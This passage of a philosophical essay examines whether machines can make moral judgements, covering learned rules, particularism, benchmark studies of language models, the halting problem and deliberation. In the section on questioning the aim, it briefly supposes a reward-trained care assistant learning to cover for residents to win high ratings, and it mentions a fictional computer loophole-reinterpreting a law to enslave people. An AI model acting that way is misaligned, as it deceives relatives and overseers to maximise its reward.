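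The pattern matches the usual human one, and *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* takes it to show that the models reproduce the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. The result is weak evidence about how a model would classify a case nobody has written about. These are probably the most discussed cases in moral philosophy, and the models were trained on that discussion, so a model could simply recall the standard answer and the standard reason. The models agreed less about who should be thrown out of an overcrowded lifeboat.

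Models could instead be scored on a large set of less familiar cases, but someone would have to decide which answers are correct. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated 100 items from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral choices. Their agreement on which action was preferable was between 0.32 and 0.36 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether an action was good for the person described was 0.92. In one set of decisions, any two annotators chose the same action about two-thirds of the time. Since each dilemma had two options, all three agreed on only about half of the dilemmas.

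A majority vote still gives every item an answer that a model can be scored against. But on the half of the items where the three annotators were split, a model marked wrong has agreed with one of them. This limits what any score on such dilemmas can mean, even a very high one. A model that matched the key on 98% of items would have learnt the majority's habits in cases where the minority may have been right. Delphi could score 92.8% and GenEth 88% partly because people broadly agree on the answers to most of their questions.

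The gap between 0.92 and 0.35 also suggests that the assistant could most reliably learn premises about what is good for a person, since people mostly agree on these. They disagree about what to do when that good conflicts with something else, and the assistant was missing this kind of premise.

### Rules that people can read and patterns that they can't

If the assistant had learnt from scored cases, its builders could print out the premise that decided the daughter's question. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that GenEth can report how two options compared on each ethical feature and cite its principle to justify the choice. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases that produced it. A relative who disagreed with the verdict could dispute a score, a clause or one of the original judgements.

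Delphi has no such clause. It has billions of numbers that together make "it's wrong" a more probable answer than "it's okay". People can probe it with slightly different cases and describe the pattern they find, as Guarini did with his much smaller network, but the description is their hypothesis about Delphi. A chat model can state a principle when asked, but that principle is another output and may not describe what produced the verdict.

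*Judging Machines*, an article by the philosopher Arno Schubbach, uses Kant to explain how deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, differs from ordinary programming. Kant defined judgement as thinking the particular as contained under the universal. A network that labels a photograph "cat" does something of this form, so Schubbach calls such networks judging machines. A programmer can explain and justify an ordinary program's output by citing the procedure it was written to follow. A deep network's behaviour comes from training, not from a predefined rule, so its judgements need a different kind of justification.

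In practice, the justification is usually a test score. This works well for photographs of cats, because people can check the answer by looking at the animal. For moral verdicts, the score measures how often the machine's verdicts match other verdicts, so we still need to know whether those are right. A score is also an average over many cases, so it doesn't explain any single verdict. If the daughter asks why the assistant refused to answer her, "it agrees with most people 93% of the time" gives her some reason to trust the refusal, but not a reason that has anything to do with her mother.

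Premise 3 of the argument is that a machine can learn analytic and synthetic rules. MedEthEx shows this for one small set of substantive principles, using definitions and scores that people supply. Delphi learns all its rules at once and doesn't separate them. When it classifies a lie to a patient as wrong, nothing in its training distinguishes what "lie" means from what lying does to patients or from how bad lying is. Quine would not have objected to that, but it makes errors harder to correct, because no one can change the moral principle separately from the definition and the facts.

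### How people infer the scope of a rule

People also learn rules from very few examples, and often can't state them. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave participants examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked them to judge what else the rule forbade. When all the examples involved someone actively causing a result, participants tended to infer that the rule forbade only causing it. When some examples involved someone allowing the result to happen, they inferred a wider rule that forbade both.

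Nichols and colleagues explain this with the "size principle" from research on how children learn words. If the examples are a random sample of what a rule forbids, then

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples and the size is the number of kinds of act the rule covers. Suppose a new care worker sees three colleagues reprimanded, each for putting the wrong tablet in a cup. A narrow rule against causing medication errors might cover four kinds of act, and a wide rule against causing or allowing them might cover eight. The three examples have a probability of 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the wide one, so they favour the narrow rule by eight to one. A single example would favour it by only two to one. If the wide rule were in force, it would be a suspicious coincidence that nobody had been reprimanded for failing to correct someone else's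 mistake.

This gives an alternative to Mikhail's view that an innate moral grammar explains why people distinguish what someone does from what they allow. A child might learn the distinction from adults' complaints, which are mostly about things people do. The experiments also suggest that a learner doesn't need 1.7 million judgements to acquire a moral rule if it already has a short list of candidate rules and some idea of how the examples were chosen. They don't show where the candidate rules come from. Participants who consider "causing" and "allowing" as possible boundaries already have a good deal of moral vocabulary.

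While Nichols's participants preferred the narrowest rule that made sense of what they saw, MedEthEx keeps the widest rule that its negative examples permit. It therefore learned a clause that can favour an action worse in every respect, even though none of the four approved actions was like that, which a cautious human learner would have noticed.

The human method of inferring rules from examples also has a risk, because the rules can miss wrongs that other people didn't condemn. If the care home's managers reprimand staff for giving residents the wrong tablet but never for misleading their relatives, a new worker might reasonably conclude that misleading relatives is allowed. An assistant that learnt from the same reprimands in the same way would falsely tell the daughter that her mother had taken the tablet.

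## Whether rules can pick out what matters in a new case

The builders can't foresee every situation the assistant will meet. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr about a dinner party she gave in the 1950s. Her rules for her three young sons were that they not go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. None of the rules forbade eating the daisies in her flower arrangement, and when she checked the table just before the party, only three stems remained.

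Most adults know not to eat a host's flowers, though nobody has given them a rule about it. A machine that makes moral judgements needs a similar ability, since it would be of little use if it could judge only the cases it had learnt from. Several philosophers have argued that rules can't provide this ability.

### A rule for applying rules

Kant gave a reason for doubt in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). If someone uses a second rule to decide whether a first one applies to a case, he then has to decide whether the second rule applies, and so on without end. At some point he must apply a rule without consulting another, and Kant called the ability to do this judgement. He thought that people could sharpen it with practice and examples but couldn't get it from instructions, which is why a doctor can know many good medical rules and still fail to see which one fits his patient.

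The assistant would soon run into this problem. It must protect residents from serious harm, including seizures, so it needs a rule about what counts as a seizure. Some seizures look like a few seconds of blank staring, so it also needs a rule for telling these from boredom, whereas an experienced nurse no longer uses rules and judges by looking.

Seo and Thorson agree that applying a rule takes more rules, "rules all the way down". They don't think this excludes machines, because they regard every rule as a procedure that a computer could run and assume that human moral reasoning is computation too. In an actual computer, the regress stops at the hardware. A processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are wired, without looking up a rule for adding. Kant's regress therefore shows that no judge, human or machine, can work from stated rules alone, but it leaves open whether a machine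 can have whatever else is needed.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a harder problem, which is what makes an application of a rule correct. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has learnt to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He thinks he is carrying on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so they don't determine what he should write after 1,000.

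Seo and Thorson take from Wittgenstein the idea that following a rule correctly depends on a community of people who use the rule and can correct one another. Arithmetic has such a community, but people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about whose corrections count. If the care workers think a misleading silence is a lie and the residents don't, the assistant can't apply the word "lie" in a way that satisfies both groups.

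Any system that learns from a finite number of cases could learn a rule that fits those cases but gives the wrong answer in a new one. Testing it on cases it hasn't seen eliminates some of the ways it could go wrong, but never all of them.

### McDowell's case against a moral code

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell used Wittgenstein's argument to attack the idea that a good person's knowledge consists of principles. He claimed that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes his alternative, in which moral knowledge is something like perception. A good person knows what to do because she has developed a distinctive way of seeing situations through experience and upbringing.

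McDowell thought that people resist this view because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that could be written down. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil suggests that this assumption is wrong even in arithmetic. People agree about what comes after 1,000 because they find the same continuation natural, and writing out the rule again wouldn't help someone who didn't.

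The comparison with perception doesn't prove that there are no rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the comparison fits grammar equally well, and grammar has rules. McDowell's claim that every code will fail is more important, but it is a prediction he doesn't prove. When a code gets a case wrong, someone can add an exception, and McDowell has to hold that the need for new exceptions would never end. That is believable for codes people write, since lawyers have been adding exceptions for centuries.

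His use of Wittgenstein also applies to far more than ethics. If even "add 2" depends on a shared sense of how to go on, so does every other concept, including "chair" and "cat". Nobody has written down a rule that identifies cats in photographs, yet machines identify them very well. So a machine may be able to apply a concept even if people can't codify it.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn McDowell's claim into an argument against autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. They want an objection that would still hold after the technology improved. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their argument like this:

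1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

Nothing in the argument is specific to weapons, so it would apply equally to the care home's assistant. Purves and his co-authors spend most of their effort on premise 2, relying on McDowell and Dancy. They cite Hubert Dreyfus on the limits of computers. He argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions.

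### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's particularism goes further than McDowell's doubts about codes, because it also rejects Ross's prima facie duties. Ross thought each duty always counts in the same direction. Dancy holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third, a view called holism about reasons.

*Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) describes two of Dancy's examples. In the first, borrowing a book normally gives me a reason to return it to the lender, but not if I find out that the book is stolen. In the second, a daughter has a pin in her heel that can't be removed painlessly, and Dancy says that the pain doesn't count against removing it. The second example is less convincing because a painless method would have been preferable, and the obvious explanation is that the pain does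 count against removing the pin but the benefit outweighs it.

The case of the missed tablet has a clearer example of a feature that can count either for or against an action. The daughter will believe whatever the assistant tells her, which is a reason to answer her if the answer is true and a reason not to if it is false.

If Dancy is right, programs like MedEthEx are built on the mistaken assumption that a feature always counts the same way. In each clause of the rule MedEthEx learnt, a higher score on a duty can only help an action, so the program could never learn that a feature helps in some cases and harms in others. Its builders could try to avoid this by choosing features that don't vary in this way. They might score honesty, for instance, and leave out whether the daughter believes the assistant. But then a person has to find the right features before the program starts learning,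 and Dancy doubts that any feature always counts the same way.

Particularists have terms for how context affects a reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example of a joke. If a remark would be funny, that is usually a reason to make it. The remark's offensiveness may defeat this reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. An audience that will appreciate the joke enables the reason, and an unduly sombre mood strengthens it.

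Generalists, who think that morality is best understood through principles, reply that holism is compatible with rules. For example, the principle "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is malicious" allows for cases where pleasure doesn't count. Lanzarone and Gobbo's default rules with exceptions have the same form. Holism would rule out a finite code only if there were infinitely many possible defeaters and enablers, which a few examples can't establish.

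Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists say that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness just is non-malicious pleasure, for instance, the principle about pleasure is no accident. The difference matters to a builder, who needs principles for new cases, because an accidental regularity gives no reason to expect that the next case will fit it.

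### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there must be a pattern, because otherwise nobody could learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. He then finds out that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides the act was right. Later he hears that many more people died as a result, and returns to his first verdict. His opinion changes twice, each time in response to a descriptive fact and in a way that other people can understand.

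Their case against particularism has roughly four steps:

1. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply the words to new cases, and others can follow what they mean.
3. This is possible only if right acts have something in common that a learner can pick up.
4. Because moral verdicts depend on descriptive facts, what right acts have in common is a pattern in those facts.

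If the pattern exists, some principle describes it, even if it is too complicated for anyone to have written down. Without a pattern, the right acts would be like an arbitrary list of names, and memorising half of it wouldn't help anyone guess the rest. This supports premise 3 of the argument for moral machines, since a machine might be able to learn from examples whatever children can.

Particularists usually reject step 4. They agree that right acts share the property of being right, and that people learn to recognise it. But they think right acts may share no pattern, or "shape", that can be described without moral words. Tsu defends this "shapeless thesis" in *Shapelessness and predication* and argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject it.

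According to McDowell, people could learn a shapeless concept because they share the concern behind a word like "cruel" and so can extend it to new acts. Someone without that concern might see nothing in common between mocking a stammer and leaving a dog in a hot car, and so wouldn't know what to call cruel next. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Benedict Smith, 2006) explains that Dancy also allows people to gain a general competence from particular cases. For Dancy, a principle can then serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a property can have. A care worker who remembers that she once regretted misleading a relative knows what to look out for with the next relative, but she hasn't already decided what to say.

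Machines could in principle provide evidence about this dispute. If a learner without any human concerns correctly applied "cruel" to new acts from descriptions that contained no moral words, this would suggest that cruelty has a descriptive shape. Language models come close to being such learners, and Delphi could distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child. But these models learnt from text written by people who have those concerns and chose their words accordingly, so their success gives Jackson, Pettit and Smith only modest support. Which side is right may not matter to someone building a machine, as long as the descriptions it receives come from people who notice what matters.

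### Jumping the queue

Queues are a convenient place to look for a pattern in exceptions, because nearly everyone knows the rule and nearly everyone sometimes lets people break it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who remained after attention checks. Participants read about people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and said whether this was acceptable. The 25 scenarios included:

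- a customer at the deli who dropped his soup spoon and needs another
- a diabetic who urgently needs sugar
- someone at the back of the bathroom queue who is about to be sick
- a passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes, and one whose flight leaves in three hours.

No simple rule fitted the answers. Participants following the rule "never jump the queue" would have rejected every case. A rule that allowed people to jump the queue only if they didn't want what the others were queuing for would have let the man without a spoon go ahead and made the diabetic wait. It would have divided the scenarios into two clear groups, but the proportion of participants who said yes varied gradually across the scenarios.

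Participants also rated how each scenario would affect the people in the queue and the person jumping it, and what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. The last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. That question is close to the test that Hooker and Kim derive from the nature of reasons, although here the correlation only describes how people judge.

Awad and colleagues infer from the gradual variation that participants weren't using a simple rule. This doesn't quite follow, because each participant could only answer yes or no. If 60% accepted a scenario, they could all have had a strict rule that allowed it, while the rest had a strict rule that didn't. It is also hard to believe that how much the queue-jumper would benefit had no detectable effect on the verdicts, since several scenarios are about urgent need. Perhaps the question about being "better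 off" didn't capture what people care about when someone is about to be sick.

The study still gives generalists some encouragement. Nobody has a list of acceptable reasons for jumping a queue, but a few questions, such as how much the others would lose and what would happen if everyone did it, seem to explain much of what people think. A machine that had learnt to apply these questions could assess an excuse it had never encountered. Awad and colleagues built a formal model of their findings in which the features of a scenario influence people's evaluations, and the evaluations influence the verdict. In some cases, such as the airport, the location also affects the verdict directly. They didn't test the model on new scenarios, however, so the study doesn't show how well the pattern holds in them.

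### Learning without stated rules

Danaher's main reply to Purves and his co-authors is that they overlook machine learning, which doesn't require the programmer to state any moral principles.

Whether this reply works depends on what "codifiable" means. A trained network is a finite set of numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them, all of which could be printed on paper. In this weak sense, everything a computer does is codifiable, and premise 1 is true. But McDowell meant a code that one person could write and others could apply, and in that stronger sense nobody has codified what a large network does. His arguments support premise 2 only in the stronger sense. They don't rule out a finite physical system that judges well, and McDowell wouldn't have wanted them to, since people are finite physical systems too. So the argument uses "codifiable" in two senses, and its conclusion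 doesn't follow.

Purves and colleagues could still appeal to the other requirements they mention, which are consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to bring principles and judgements about cases into balance. They doubt that a computer could have any of these. But these are separate objections, because they would apply even if moral judgement were fully codifiable.

A network thus removes the argument that machines can't judge new cases in principle, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to trust its judgements. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that builders face a trilemma about how a machine should interpret moral words:

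- **Strict definitions.** The machine applies them mechanically, with results that people find inhuman. If the assistant uses its definition of a lie in this way, it may tell the daughter that the nurse put the tablet out at eight. This is true, so it isn't a lie, but it is just as misleading.
- **Flexible definitions.** The machine can exploit loopholes. Arvan's example is the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which reinterprets a law against harming human beings as a duty to protect humanity, and enslaves people for their own good.
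- **Learning from people.** The machine will probably copy human failings, such as theft and murder, and may magnify them because it is more capable than people are.

The last option is less bad than Arvan suggests, because people condemn many things that they still do. A system that copied human conduct would sometimes steal, but one that learnt from human verdicts, as Delphi did, would learn that stealing is wrong. It would still be unpredictable, because nobody can tell from inspecting a network how it will interpret "lie" in a conversation unlike any it has learnt from. Arvan thinks that people deal with the trilemma by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another over what their principles mean, and he is optimistic that machines could eventually do this better than people.

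Graff made a more pessimistic argument in 2024, drawing on McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle. On this view, moral competence requires moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. Graff argues that systems with fixed rules are too rigid to have this skill, because situations can differ in too many ways. Systems that learn from examples are more flexible, but they may generalise in ways that no person would. People learn well from moral examples because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their needs, practices and natural reactions. Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to be fully competent, but might manage in limited areas of public morality that require less sensitivity.

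The point about learning systems is a good account of what could go wrong. Wittgenstein's pupil goes wrong after 1,000 because the usual continuation doesn't come naturally to him, and there is no reason it should come naturally to a network. But although a language model doesn't live a human life, it has learnt from an enormous written record of human lives, including what people complain about, apologise for and forgive. The argument doesn't settle whether that record is enough. We can find out by giving models new cases in which nobody has pointed out what matters.

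### Burying the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Discerning What Matters*. They complain that most moral tests for language models use prepared stories in which almost every detail is morally relevant, so the story's writer has already filtered out much of what doesn't matter. The missed tablet case, as told here, has the same problem because it came with a short list of facts. A real care log might have hundreds of entries about meals, visitors and light bulbs, and one recording that the mother saw double after her last dose.

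Their first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. Six language models and a group of ordinary people each did five things for every story they received:

1. list its morally relevant features
2. divide 100 points between these features according to their importance
3. explain why each feature matters
4. reach an overall judgement
5. say what further information would help.

A further 590 people then compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each task. Kilov and colleagues used these comparisons to estimate a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero. If the model's score is β, the estimated probability that an assessor prefers its answer to the human one is

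P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

so a score of zero means an even chance.

The models did at least as well as the people on every task. The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, with relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. The researchers also removed morally loaded words that might give the answer away. This time, 586 assessors compared answers, some of which came from professional philosophers. The table shows the scores for identifying the relevant features, converted to percentages, wherever a model differed significantly from the human answers.

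| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published stories | Preferred to the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than people at weighing the features in the new stories. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons for the features they had listed or in drawing a conclusion from them. Gemini was better than people at identifying what further information would help, which would be useful in an assistant that doesn't know why a resident skipped her tablet.

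Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal and conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate how well models reason about morality. The direction of the change fits this conclusion, but the change is modest. Claude did worst, yet it had the better answer in about four comparisons out of ten. Three of the six models did no worse than people at finding the relevant features. With so many models and tasks, one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance, though Claude's is too large for that to be likely.

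It is also hard to tell what caused the change. The new stories hid the relevant facts, but they were also unpublished, so the models may have done better on the old ones because they had seen them in training. The human answers were new too, and most of the assessors lived in Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, the researchers had four to six human answers for each story and chose the best, and they chose in a similar way in the second. For the models, they always used the first answer, so the comparison probably underrates the models relative to an average person. However, Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the assessors, and language models are good at writing fluent prose. The professional philosophers did no better than the other people on any task,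 either because training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases or because the assessors couldn't tell when it did.

These results partly support Graff's argument, because the models were weak in moral sensitivity and not in the reasoning that followed. But if a shared form of life were necessary for finding what matters, all six models should have struggled, and three of them did about as well as hand-picked human answers. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The test used only 12 stories, all about personal relationships, which is a small sample of what a machine might meet. The experiment is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence about machines in general.

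### What the halting problem rules out

Testing a machine on 12 stories, or even 12,000, can't guarantee that it will judge the next one correctly. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses a mathematical result to argue that no such guarantee is possible for machines that learn their principles from examples, and that these machines therefore can't be moral agents.

The result is Alan Turing's solution to the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it would be useful to have a program that could always tell which will happen. Turing's work of 1936 implies that there can't be one. A standard version of the proof goes like this:

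1. Suppose that a program H can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will stop.
2. Write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. D then does the opposite. It runs for ever if H answers "stops", and it stops if H answers "runs for ever".
3. Run D on its own code. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite.
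4. So H is wrong about D, which contradicts the supposition.

Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learnt commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It is about to strike an airbase when it detects civilians near the target, whom the enemy is presumably using as human shields. The drone has to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish in advance that the drone will always reach a decision, and that an agent that might fail to decide isn't a moral agent.

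A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 supports a stronger claim about checking machines than Passamonti makes. It extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to almost every property of what programs compute. It implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether all its moral verdicts are correct, even if people agreed completely about which verdicts were correct.

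But the theorems only rule out having a single method that works for every possible program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program stops, and for many programs this is easy. MedEthEx compares a few numbers and finishes. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, and developers can limit how many outputs a language model produces. The drone's designers could add a timer that aborts the strike unless the drone has confirmed it within two seconds. The civilians would then be safe, even if, as Passamonti might say, aborting wouldn't be the drone's own decision. The danger in the example comes entirely from making the strike the default.

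The contrast with people is also weaker than Passamonti's argument requires. Passamonti assumes without argument that a human operator would always reach a decision, if necessary with a senior officer's help, but people do freeze or run out of time. If Seo and Thorson are right that human moral reasoning is a kind of computation, the halting problem applies to people too. Even if they are wrong, it doesn't follow that people always decide, let alone decide correctly.

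Danaher gives an example, with invented figures, of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and error-prone in the field, and who selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon that can't use moral reasons at all selects such a target 5% of the time. Neither comes with a guarantee, so the lack of one is not a reason to think that machines judge worse than people. Only their records could show which makes fewer mistakes.

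## What deliberation does beyond classification

A good record wouldn't satisfy the critics who say that machines don't deliberate, because their complaint is about how a machine reaches its verdicts. Their argument has two premises:

1. Only an agent that deliberates can make moral judgements.
2. A machine that applies learnt rules to a described situation and then outputs a label doesn't deliberate.
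3. So such a machine doesn't make moral judgements.

The first premise is too strong if it requires deliberation before every judgement. A visitor who sees a carer slap a resident knows at once that it is wrong, and this is surely a moral judgement. Groff and Symons point out in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that even on Aristotle's demanding account, people with sound habits can often act well without deliberate choice. A more plausible premise is that a judge must be able to deliberate when habit isn't enough. The second premise must then be that the machine can't deliberate, and whether that is true depends on what deliberation involves.

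### The same call, with a care worker

Suppose a care worker answers the daughter's call instead of the assistant. The worker has the facts in the log and can answer yes, answer no or refuse to say.

She doesn't know why the mother left the tablet, so she asks the daughter to hold and goes to find out. The mother says the last one gave her double vision. This changes the problem, because the dose may be wrong and a doctor ought to hear about it. A program that labels whatever description it receives would have labelled the case without learning this.

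The care worker then suggests that the mother tell her daughter herself, and offers to sit with her while she does. Nobody would have to lie, the mother would decide what to disclose, and the daughter would learn about the tablet. A classifier could have approved this option only if someone had included it in the list of options.

The mother refuses because she is afraid that her daughter will move her to another home. Now the care worker has to weigh the risk of a seizure against the mother's wishes. She decides that the nurse must know tonight but the daughter doesn't have to.

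She still has to say something on the telephone. She has always believed that declining to answer is honest. But if she declines only when something is wrong, relatives will learn what a refusal means, and until they do, they may wrongly assume that all is well. So she changes her rule to telling every relative that she doesn't discuss medicines, whether or not there is anything to hide.

Finally, the care worker acts. She gives the daughter this answer, rings the nurse and signs the log entry. If the daughter complains the next day, the care worker will have to defend what she did or admit that it was a mistake. Labelling an action "permissible" doesn't commit anyone to do either.

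Classification starts with fixed facts, options and principles, but the care worker changed all three before she reached her decision. Only the weighing in her deliberation resembles what programs such as MedEthEx do.

### Changing a verdict

People also deliberate about cases they have already classified. Thomson's story of the sick violinist is meant to prompt this. Guarini describes the reasoning as analogical, meaning that it uses a source case on which people agree to settle a target case on which they don't. Some readers who had condemned abortion after rape decided that they couldn't hold both that verdict and their verdict on the violinist.

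Guarini argues that this reasoning doesn't depend on a "total" standard, a rule without exceptions. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did something wrong, and no further information can change that. Someone with a total standard covering both of Thomson's cases could classify each one without comparing them.

The care worker could compare two of her own verdicts. She thinks it would be wrong to tell the daughter that her mother took the tablet, but permissible to change the subject and let the daughter assume it. Both would leave the daughter with the same false belief. Unless the difference between saying something and letting someone assume it justifies different verdicts, the care worker has to change one of them.

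Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts that his network can't by itself represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone. But he suggests that a higher-level process could use the similarities the network has learnt. It might search for pairs of cases that the network stores close together but labels differently, and this search would be easy to program. Deciding which label to change is harder, because similarity alone doesn't show whether to relabel abortion as permissible or disconnecting the violinist as wrong.

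### Questioning the aim

The care worker can also ask whether she is trying to achieve the right thing. Sparks requires this ability of a moral judge and calls it "reflective distance" from one's own motivations.

He looks for something similar in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called a reward. The program doesn't choose its reward, and the reward determines what it does. Moral judgements seem to share both features. But a program with a fixed reward cannot question the goal of maximising it. Suppose the builders reward the assistant whenever a resident rates a conversation highly. It may learn that residents like it to cover for them, and nothing it learns afterwards will lead it to evaluate whether it should please them.

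Sparks thinks that a program trained to predict people's moral verdicts has the same defect. Such a program also risks freezing moral thought at one time and place, because it copies the judgements of imperfect people who might later have changed their minds.

Sparks is more hopeful about a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. But people sometimes want terrible things. Russell answers that a malicious preference frustrates other people's preferences and so loses some of its weight. Sparks replies that it should have no weight at all, even if everyone shares it. Moore's open question becomes a design requirement here, because a machine that is certain an act would satisfy everyone's preferences should still be able to ask whether the act is right.

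A judge could not meet the requirement if she had to step back from all her aims at once, because she would have nothing left to judge them by. Sparks asks what could end this kind of reflection. People usually manage by questioning one aim in light of others. The care worker might notice that she wants the mother to like her, and discount this because she also wants the mother to be safe. A machine with several aims could in principle do the same, and Sparks sees no reason to think machines with reflective distance are impossible.

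The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a different distinction in 2008, between reasoning about ethics and facing an ethical decision. A program can reason about ethics much as other programs reason about tax. To face an ethical decision, McDermott argued, an agent must have interests of its own that conflict with what it thinks it ought to do. If the care worker had forgotten to hand out the tablet, she would face such a decision, because she has a job, unlike the assistant, and might lose it by telling the truth.

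This distinction is more convincing for decisions than for judgements. A retired nurse who reads about the case can judge that lying to the daughter would be wrong, even though she has nothing at stake. McDermott's point therefore gives us reason to doubt that a machine could stand behind a decision as the care worker does, but it doesn't show that a machine can't judge.

### Wise adults and nice teenagers

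Aristotle called the ability to see what to do in a particular situation *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In his account, full moral virtue combines it with good character, including the right emotional reactions. Groff and Symons argue that machines can't have practical wisdom.

They grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on a large collection of praiseworthy decisions could act as well as a person with good habits. They call this the morality of a nice teenager, following the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that well-meaning adolescents lack something that morally mature adults have. In one example, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to hear a band he has always wanted to see. The teenager insists that the promise must be kept, but at least some adults would forgive the person for going to the concert.

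Groff and Symons's main argument is about conflicts of this kind. A machine might learn from some examples to be honest and from others to be kind, but it could only decide arbitrarily which matters more when it can't be both. Its builders could add a third set of examples to teach it when to put honesty first, but Groff and Symons ask whether that lesson might itself need ranking against something else. They think the only rule that identifies the wise choice in every situation is to do what a wise person would do.

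MedEthEx is a small counterexample to the claim about ranking. It resolves conflicts between duties in line with ethicists' verdicts, so its ranking isn't arbitrary, although Groff and Symons could fairly reply that handling 18 possible cases isn't wisdom. The regress of training sets is a weaker argument because it applies to people too. The care worker's sense of when kindness outweighs honesty came from upbringing and experience, and it may need correcting. She corrects it when a case goes badly, without needing a separate faculty for each correction.

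Groff and Symons also define practical wisdom as a power that nobody can turn into a program. By that definition no program has it, but it is an open question whether people do. Adults judge better than teenagers, which is evidence that they have learnt something, but a computer might be able to learn it too. Groff and Symons acknowledge that little of their argument would be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian. One of their examples is Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot trained to follow 19 rules, which couldn't adjudicate between them. Its failure is poor evidence about what later systems can do.

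### A program that revises its principles

A defender of machine judgement can answer the critics by writing down a procedure that does what they think a machine can't. The obvious candidate is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other, but philosophers have usually described it loosely. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) remarks that wide reflective equilibrium, which also takes in background theories from science and philosophy, is not anything like an algorithm for moral decisions and is not presented as one.

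*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) models the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, which leaves out background theories. The model begins with a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. The agent's commitments are the sentences it currently accepts. They may be general or particular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says of moral judgements in the method as a whole. The commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contain less obvious contradictions. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and its sentences are called principles.

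The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations.

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It is A = 1 − (d/N)², where d adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply. It adds 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies or rules out but on which the agent has no view.
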